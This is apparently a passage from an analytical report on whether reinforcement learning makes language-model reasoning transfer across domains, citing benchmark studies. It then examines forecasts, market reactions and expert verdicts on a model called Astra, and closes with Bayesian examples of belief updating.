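In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated much of this experiment with 48,000 problems from the same collection. They used Qwen3-14B-Base again and added Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, which had already been trained to follow instructions.

| Test | Qwen, before and after | Gemma, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.5% → 87.4% | 80.9% → 82.9% |
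| GPQA | 42.4% → 47.3% | 38.1% → 35.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.4% → 35.3% | 30.5% → 30.8% |
| ACPBench | 54.3% → 66.1% | 69.3% → 65.0% |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9% → 22.7% | 43.3% → 52.6% |
| IFEval | 66.2% → 59.6% | 69.3% → 68.1% |

In a rerun, the same Qwen model scored 54.3% on ACPBench before any training, compared with 10.7% in the earlier study. Most of the earlier study's 55-point gain therefore probably came from how the test prompted the model or extracted its answers. The rerun's gain of about 12 points is a better estimate of how much the model learned.

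The small gain on IFEval also did not reappear in the rerun. Outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight of 14 tests and Gemma on only four. The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14. However, Gemma gained little in mathematics itself, so it had less to transfer.

Imitation again did more damage than reinforcement learning. It raised Qwen's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, from 14.3% to 63.0%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 33.1%. But after imitation, Qwen's IFEval score fell to 22.0%. Learning more in the trained domain evidently does not guarantee more transfer.

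Other work from 2026 suggests that the contrast between the two methods depends partly on the data and the length of training. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that performance in other domains first fell during imitation training, then recovered and improved. Researchers who stop training early can therefore mistake the dip for the final result. Training on checked, detailed solutions consistently improved performance in other domains but made the model less safe. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that imitation transferred about as well as reinforcement learning when it used as many sampled solutions. More solutions cover more methods, so the model is more likely to have seen one that works on a new problem.

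### Domains that need their own data

Finding out which domains benefit from training on others requires training on more than mathematics. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) introduced Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems in six domains, in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. To test transfer between domains, they took 3,000 problems from each domain and used reinforcement learning to train separate copies of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

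Training in other domains readily raised scores in mathematics, programming and science, but scores in logic, simulation (predicting what a program will do) and questions about tables improved substantially only after training in those domains. The larger model showed much the same pattern. The researchers suggest that pretraining, the long first stage of learning from text, had given the models extensive knowledge of mathematics, programming and science, which training in almost any domain could bring out.

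The difficulty of the tests, rather than their unfamiliarity, could explain these results. Even within mathematics and programming, training on other tasks raised scores much more on easy tests than on hard ones. Where scores started very low, as on ARC-AGI, they hardly rose without training on that test's own data. Because tests in unfamiliar domains were often also difficult, the experiment could not separate the two effects.

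On zebra puzzles, in which the solver fills a grid from clues, two 7-billion-parameter models that other teams had trained on mathematics scored 1% or less, while a model trained on all of Guru scored 39%. The scoring gives partial credit, so even guesses should usually earn more than 1%. The mathematics models may have scored so low because they couldn't present answers in a format the software could read, which would hide any transfer from their training.

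*When Domains Interact* (2026) also found that training on other kinds of task did little to improve logic. Training on logic problems brought a model to about 97% on a logic test, while training on mathematics, science or other puzzles left it at around 30%.

The pretraining explanation doesn't easily account for law and medicine, since the internet has plenty of text on both. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each, one in mathematics, one in programming and one in fields that depend on knowledge, such as law, medicine and finance. Training on mathematics improved programming, but training on either one didn't improve the knowledge-based fields. After mathematics training, scores rose by 3.1 percentage points in mathematics and fell by 1.8 points across everything else.

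Training on the knowledge-based questions improved the model's mathematics but made it worse at the knowledge-based tests. One possible reason is that practice helps most where a model already has the facts but makes mistakes using them. A question about a rare disease may require a fact the model lacks. Hu and colleagues instead emphasise that legal and medical problems share no common template. Their results also depend on the base model, since mathematics training gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct a small but statistically significant gain of 1.4 points outside mathematics.

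Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training on ordinary chat requests, with a second model grading the answers, improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Gains in open-ended tasks required that kind of grader, and rewards from an automatic checker soon stopped helping. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found improvements over the base model in nine of 12 pairs of domains. Training on mathematics helped every other domain, but training on database queries made mathematics worse. Mathematics was the hardest domain to improve by training on other domains in that study and one of the easiest in the Guru study, so the ranking of domains varies with the models and tests.

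### From games to mathematics

Games are a stricter test of transfer because they contain no mathematics lessons. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play noughts and crosses, a tiny version of poker and a negotiation game against themselves. They then measured the models' average scores on six mathematics tests, one science test and one general knowledge test. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models to imitate 25,000 expert games.

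| Model | Before | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Training against an opponent that moved at random caused performance to collapse, so extra practice alone does not explain the gains. Another model classified the reasoning, and working through cases one by one was about as common in the mathematics solutions (71%) as in the games (72%). Calculating expected values was common in the games (78%) but less so in mathematics (28%), where fewer problems call for it.

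The gains were largest for base models and smallest for models that had already been trained in instructions or reasoning. The poker game alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4%, a gain of nine points, compared with ten and a half for all three games. The game probably taught the model to use methods it already had, since a three-card game can hardly teach much Olympiad mathematics. The DeepSeek model gained only 1.4 points, probably because earlier training had already largely taught it to do this.

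In *Play to Generalize* (2025), Xie, Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can read images, on 36,000 examples from the video game Snake and 36,000 from a task about rotated objects. Its average on three mathematics tests rose from 47.7% to 50.6%, and its average on geometry rose from 44.8% to 57.1%. As a control, they trained the model on Snake alone with random moves marked as correct. That model averaged 49.4% across mathematics, geometry and questions about pictures of blocks, compared with 49.1% for the base model and 62.3% after proper training, so the content of the feedback clearly mattered.

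However, the game prompts included advice written by another AI model, such as to find the nearest apple by adding horizontal and vertical distances. Without this advice, training on Snake raised scores by 0.3 points instead of 1.7 in mathematics, and by 5.3 instead of 10.2 in geometry. Much of the apparent transfer from the game to mathematics therefore came from mathematical hints. The gain on pictures of blocks hardly depended on these hints.

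The paper also reports that a model trained on games scored 28.7 points higher in geometry than another team's model trained on mathematics. But the mathematics-trained model scored only 3.8% on one of the two geometry tests, where the base model had scored 45.6%. It more likely failed to give answers in the expected form than lost its ability to do geometry.

In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model was trained only on logic puzzles after pretraining. The share of hard Olympiad problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. Earlier work on puzzles had mixed in mathematics problems, so the source of the gain was uncertain. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that training on games improved a small model's algebra by 21.8%, although the model remained poor at the games. Because it had not learned to play the games well, the improvement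 in algebra must have come from something else, perhaps better habits in writing out answers.

Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by choosing a test on which the base model already formats its answers correctly. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports such a test for a model trained to find counterexamples to mathematical claims. On school word problems, the base model formatted its answers well and scored 83%. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 88%, while imitation left it nearly unchanged at 82%. Better formatting probably does not explain the modest five-point gain from reinforcement learning.

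### Drawing out ability and creating it

A real gain in reasoning can still come from an ability that the base model had but seldom used. To test for this, researchers let both models try each problem many times. If a model solves a problem with probability p in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in N independent attempts is

**pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ**

Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves each one 5% of the time, while the trained model solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, the trained model's average score is 45% and the base model's is 5%. With 100 attempts per problem, where one success is enough, the base model averages about 99% and the trained model 50%. In this case, training has made the model more reliable on one problem but unable to solve the other.

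Cheng, Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B-Base and its mathematics-trained version up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

| Test | One attempt, before and after | 1,024 attempts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| GPQA | 36.7% → 46.0% | 100% → 97.5% |
| BoxNet (planning puzzle) | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |

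On most of these tests, the base model could solve nearly everything that the trained model could, given enough attempts. This suggests that training mostly drew out existing ability. But each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the fall in 2024 and the rise in 2025 each amount to two problems. GPQA is multiple choice, so a model with 1,024 guesses will nearly always pick the right option at least once. BoxNet is more informative because the base model rarely succeeded at it, and training on mathematics increased the number of puzzles the model could solve.

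The Guru study found a similar difference. On the 2024 AIME, its trained 7-billion-parameter model lost its lead over the base model at 64 attempts, but on zebra puzzles, training expanded what both model sizes could solve. The number of attempts at which the base model caught up also changed when the researchers varied how randomly the models chose words, so pass@N is an imperfect measure of what a model can do.

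Training may give a model new abilities even if its pass@N falls. According to *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), continued practice on problems that a model already solves reduces the variety of its attempts and lowers its pass@N, whatever else it learns. When the researchers updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's.

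*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how what looks like a new ability can arise from old ones. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 70,000 attempts, so it will almost always fail a test that allows 1,024 attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, without teaching it any new kind of step, the model will solve the problem about 8% of the time.

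Researchers have also compared how models reason before and after training. Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared 16 answers per question and found that 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's answers. This is weak evidence of new strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examined the internal features of another model and found that training mostly strengthened existing features linked to reasoning, but that 13 features appeared to be new. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changed which answers a model produced without reshaping its internal representation of arithmetic errors. Short training runs seem mostly to draw out and improve existing ability,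 with some signs of new ability where the base model was weak.

### Consequences for shared and separate abilities

Logic and database queries gained little or nothing from progress elsewhere, which the pure shared-ability model (S) does not easily explain. The pure domain-by-domain model (D) fits poorly with the finding that training on puzzles and simple games improved mathematics. The toolbox version of D, in which domains share methods but not knowledge, fits these results better.

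If training draws out ability that models already have, that would also explain why transfer is strongest among domains common in pretraining, where models have the most ability to draw out. When a model succeeds at an unfamiliar task, we should therefore expect the most improvement in domains where it has the necessary knowledge but uses it unreliably.

These conclusions come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen family, and from public tests that may have been in the base models' pretraining data. Qwen may be a special case, because other researchers found that even random rewards can improve its performance in mathematics but help other model families much less. Many of the runs were also short, with 200 training steps in the rerun and 400 in the self-play experiment.

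The laboratories train far larger models on many purpose-built environments and do not publish comparable experiments. OpenAI has called the method behind its Olympiad model general-purpose, but outsiders cannot measure how far its gains transferred. The small studies do not settle what happens at that scale. Hu and colleagues found that gains in the trained domain grew faster with model size than gains elsewhere. In the Guru study, training on all six domains generally matched or beat training on the target domain alone, but this did not test transfer because the six included the target domain. A laboratory could test transfer by leaving one domain out of a large training run and publishing the model's scores in that domain before and after.

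## What forecasters expected and how they changed their minds

Most people judge a success like Astra's by comparing it with what they had expected, rather than by consulting experiments on transfer. The forecasts they wrote down beforehand are the best record of those expectations.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics from 169 people. Some were experts in one of these fields, and the others were superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record of predicting events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. On four tests of AI, models did better than either group had thought likely.

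| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
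| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The experts' 8.6% for the Olympiad is close to the 8% that Christiano gave in his bet with Yudkowsky the same year.

If the four results were independent, multiplying their ratios would give about 65, and an observer who had trusted both groups equally might now be 98% sure that the experts had the better picture of AI. But the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models probably explains most of each result. If the four results count as one piece of evidence with a ratio of about 3, the observer should be only 75% sure.

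Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, and this could also explain why the experts did better on AI, regardless of how well they understood it. In climate technology, domain experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but there it made them less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

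Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. FRI attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation but still didn't beat the trend rule. These results support starting from a trend line, as the trend view recommends, though most of the questions weren't about AI.

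People's accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about risks to humanity by 2100. So having predicted the gold medal is some reason to trust a person's forecasts about the next few benchmarks, but hardly any reason to trust their forecasts about the rest of the century.

Fifteen forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, came much closer than the tournament's participants, who had thought a gold medal in 2025 unlikely. Asked *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?*, they gave a median date of November 2025, with a 25% chance of a date before late June of that year. The models that reached gold standard in July were experimental, so they didn't meet the question's requirement of public availability.

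### Newer forecasts of benchmark scores

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In late 2025 it asked them to forecast the best score any model would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33% by the time the survey results came out.

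The benchmark's problems change over time, so models may score lower on a later set. Even if they do, FRI says that its question will resolve to at least 33%, so the median forecast for 2026 is too low. A comment on FRI's post gives a reason to interpret the jump cautiously. The set had only 15 problems, and the four best earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 solved five, which raised the number of problems solved by at least one model from three to five.

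A score of 33% on 15 problems is also an imprecise measure of ability. If the problems are a random sample of their kind, the 95% interval for GPT-5.2's true success rate runs from about 12% to 62%, so the true rate could be close to the experts' 14%. The result is strong evidence that the forecast was wrong about the score, but weaker evidence of how much it misjudged the model's ability.

Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared a survey's median forecasts with year-end results. The forecasts were about right for FrontierMath and for RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. They were fairly close for OSWorld, which tests computer use, and for SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair. The exception was Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch's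 analysis suggests that some respondents ignored the existing trend and reasoned from how hard the exercises seemed. Judging by apparent difficulty had also misled people about chess.

A median also hides disagreement. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that roughly half the variation in FRI's panel forecasts comes from uncertainty within each expert's own forecast and half from differences between experts. A result that surprises the median expert may therefore be what many other panellists expected. On the programming benchmark, for example, a quarter of the superforecasters predicted a score of at least 60% by 2030, almost double the median expert's figure.

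### Why forecast dates move

Forecasters on Metaculus also predict when a system will meet the site's conditions for "weakly general AI". In August 2025 their median forecast was April 2027. By July 2026 it had moved to August 2028, although benchmark scores had risen in the meantime.

A forecast date can move later simply because time passes, even if the forecaster has not lost confidence in AI progress. Suppose a forecaster thinks the event has the same chance of happening every month. In August 2025 the median wait was 20 months, which implies a monthly chance of about 3.4%. If the event has not happened 11 months later, the median wait is still 20 months, so the forecast date is 11 months later with the same monthly chance. In August 2025 the forecaster could have predicted a 68% chance of this slip and a 32% chance that the event would happen first.

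On that assumption, the passage of time explains 11 of the 16 months by which the median moved. The other five may mean that forecasters became more pessimistic about AI, or that they doubt anyone will run the exact tests the question requires, but the median alone cannot show which.

The slip is consistent with conservation of expected evidence because a chance of early arrival offsets it. Forecasters make a mistake only when they expect, on balance, to move their estimate in a known direction and don't move it now. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has written about this problem, which he calls predictable updating. Someone who knows that forecasters were too low on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad, and who expects their own next forecast to be too low as well, should raise it now. But Epoch's comparison shows that raising every forecast by a fixed amount is risky, because doing so would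 have helped with Cybench but made the good forecasts for 2025 worse.

Forecasters can also state a future revision in advance as a conditional probability. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament more than quadrupled their estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI when they assumed that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070. For any one person, the rules of probability require that

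**P(extinction) ≥ P(AGI) × P(extinction | AGI)**

If someone's estimate of the risk quadruples when they assume AGI will arrive by 2070, they can give AGI by 2070 a probability of at most 25%. If a run of AI successes later convinced them that AGI by then was nearly certain, their estimate of the risk should rise about fourfold, even if their view of how dangerous AGI would be hadn't changed.

*Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* argues that GPT-5 was only a small improvement over o3 but was on trend and far better than GPT-4. It adds that even a truly disappointing model from one laboratory would not have meant that major progress was years away. A forecaster can accept this and still give more weight to an impressive model. If disappointments are common whatever the pace of progress, each one should change a forecast only slightly, while a rare success can change it much more.

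### Chollet's revisions

Chollet has changed his mind more than once about how far away AGI is. In 2024 he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards it "by five to 10 years". He thought large language models were a dead end and were taking money away from other approaches, according to Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. AI Fire's *François Chollet Just Halved the AGI Timeline* reports that he later cut his estimate from ten years to five because models were beginning to adapt to novel problems without earlier examples. A profile on MEXC says he expects significant developments around 2030.

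This revision fits Chollet's theory, because he had always said that adapting to new problems would count as evidence. It fits less well with his view that language models were a dead end, since the reasoning models that changed his mind were developed from them.

He also told an interviewer in advance that any rapid rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. After Astra, ARC Prize repeated what it had said at launch, that mastering the ARC-AGI-3 games was no proof of AGI. The two statements are compatible, since a rapid rise in scores could be a warning sign of AGI before it arrives.

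### Financial markets as forecasters

Share prices are another record of expectations, because investors lose money when they are wrong. On 8 September 2026, the first day of trading after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, Nvidia's shares fell 2%. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15%. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, suggests that Nvidia fell either because investors didn't believe Huang or because they had already expected AGI. Gil Luria, an analyst she interviewed, pointed out that the companies most dependent on OpenAI had gained. Their gains may mean that investors expected OpenAI to win business from its rivals, which it could do without having built AGI.

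The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that real interest rates (rates after inflation) are a clearer signal than share prices. By his rule of thumb, each percentage point of extra economic growth should add about a point to real rates. If investors expected AI to bring growth of 10% a year, real rates would be near 10%. They were far below that, and Astra hardly moved them. This is evidence about expected economic growth, which could stay modest even if a model learns new games as efficiently as people do.

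Halperin also cited a paper by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields have fallen on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases. He said this would suggest that the market had on average been disappointed. But if investors could foresee a fall after each release, they would buy bonds beforehand, and the pattern would largely disappear. So if the market was disappointed on average, either investors repeatedly expected too much or the sample is unrepresentative. Fear could also lower yields, because investors who worry about AI's risks may move money into government bonds. Halperin mentioned this possibility when explaining why share prices are hard to interpret.

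### Four verdicts on Astra

People reacted to Astra in very different ways. Part of the disagreement was about what "AGI" means, since the term has no universally accepted definition (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*).

| | Is Astra AGI? | What AGI means to him | Interest in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI | Probably | Competence at almost any intellectual task done on a computer | His company sells Astra |
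| Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia | Yes | In March, creating a $1 billion company; in September, no definition | Nvidia supplies and part-owns OpenAI |
| Mike Knoop, co-founder of ARC Prize | Not shown | Acquiring any skill a human can, as efficiently | He co-founded a company seeking AGI by another method |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | Not shown | Robust, flexible competence in a wide range of situations | He has a public bet and a long record as a critic |

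A few months before the launch, Brockman said of AGI that he was "70 to 80% there." R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that he told an interviewer AGI would still have uneven abilities, but that its minimum level would cover almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. At the launch, he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him at greater length, predicting that people would look back and date AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model.

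Brockman's definition is about a model's weakest results. Astra's game results are among its strongest, so they are poor evidence for his claim. Searching for ordinary computer tasks that Astra cannot do would test the claim much better.

Huang said in March, more than five months before Astra, that AGI already existed. The podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him when an AI could start and run a technology company worth over $1 billion. Huang answered "I think it's now", but stressed that the company would not have to last (Jacobs, 2026, *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*). He put the chance of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. Astra can't have changed his answer, which was already yes, and success at puzzle games is little evidence that an AI can run a company.

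Forecasters expect that kind of success much later. FRI's panel considered a harder version, in which at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees each report a value of $10 billion. The median expert gave this a 5% chance by the end of 2027 and 50% by the end of 2032.

Huang's company also had a large financial stake in OpenAI when he made his September announcement. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and that OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution. He argued that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. Pachocki evidently took Astra's abilities as seriously as Huang did,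 but drew a different practical conclusion.

Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The games are relevant to ARC Prize's definition of AGI because they test how efficiently a player learns, but they cover only a narrow range of the skills a human can acquire, and the definition includes all of them. Knoop also founded a company with Chollet that pursues AGI through program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs, so he has a reason to hope that OpenAI has not succeeded first. Even so, Greg Kamradt, the president of Knoop's ARC Prize, called Astra the best model the organisation had ever tested.

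Marcus (2026) gave the most detailed reading of the four in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, written on launch day. He called the model impressive and relayed reports that it was a genuine advance. He felt vindicated because he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and Astra's notes recorded the rules of the games in a compact code. He thought the key question was how robust this ability is. He expected many failures on open-ended tasks and the best results where software can check the answers.

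The notes support Marcus's theory less than he suggests. They show that Astra writes in symbols when that helps, as people do on paper, but they don't show that its network contains the kind of symbolic machinery he has called for. He acknowledged that little is publicly known about how the system works. His predictions are more useful because other people can check them.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued in an earlier essay, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, that "AGI" originally meant flexible competence that carries over to novel situations, and that high benchmark scores do not establish it. Marcus also has a bet about AI progress with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, at odds of 10:1 and based on ten tasks. On 3 September Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had managed any of them. Three days later, according to Diario TI, he estimated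 that Astra might meet one or two. One of the tasks, mastering a new video game within hours, closely resembles what Astra did.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the ten tasks seem to require superintelligence, and that Marcus had earlier helped to develop a different definition. That definition, in *A Definition of AGI (2025)*, requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The objection has some force, since another task is to write an Oscar-quality screenplay, which few well-educated adults could do. In October 2025, AI systems could handle about half of the tests that the earlier definition's developers adapted from human psychology. Repeating those tests with Astra would give a clearer answer than the bet.

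Forecasters in the 2022 tournament estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, a question that avoided the need to define AGI. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

### How equally surprised people can move apart

Even people who agree on a definition and find a result equally surprising can draw opposite conclusions from it. Suppose an AI system has a 30% chance of success at an unfamiliar task if the shared-ability model (S) is true or if its developers secretly prepared it for the task, and a 5% chance if the domain-by-domain model (D) is true and they did not prepare it. Before the test, Anna gives S a 50% chance and hidden preparation 10%, while Ben gives S 10% and hidden preparation 50%. Both treat S and hidden preparation as independent.

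For both Anna and Ben, the combination of D and no preparation has a probability of 45%. Anna gets this figure from 0.5 × 0.9 and Ben from 0.9 × 0.5. Each therefore gives success a probability of

**0.55 × 0.30 + 0.45 × 0.05 = 18.75%**

The model succeeds, and Bayes' rule gives the following results.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in S before the test | 50% | 10% |
| Belief in hidden preparation before the test | 10% | 50% |
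| Belief in S after the success | 80% | 16% |
| Belief in hidden preparation after the success | 16% | 80% |
| Belief in S if an audit then finds no preparation | 86% | 40% |
| Belief in S if an audit then finds preparation | 50% | 10% |

Anna and Ben were equally surprised, and both correctly raised their belief in S. But their probabilities for S now differ by 64 percentage points, up from 40, because each attributes the success mainly to the explanation they already thought more likely.

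Real forecasters can be just as hard to reconcile. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and domain experts still disagreed about the risk of extinction from AI after months of debate, even with rewards for persuading others. Anna and Ben would do better to get an audit of the training data than to argue about the success. The gap between them would shrink to 46 points if the audit found no preparation for the task, and to 40 if it found some.

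More successes would help only if the risk that the developers had prepared the model were independent from task to task. Each success would then multiply Anna's odds on S by 4 and Ben's by about 1.7, and Ben would need five successes in all to consider S more likely than D. If the developers had prepared the model either for every task or for none, further successes could never raise Ben's probability for S above about 18%, because hidden preparation would make them just as likely.
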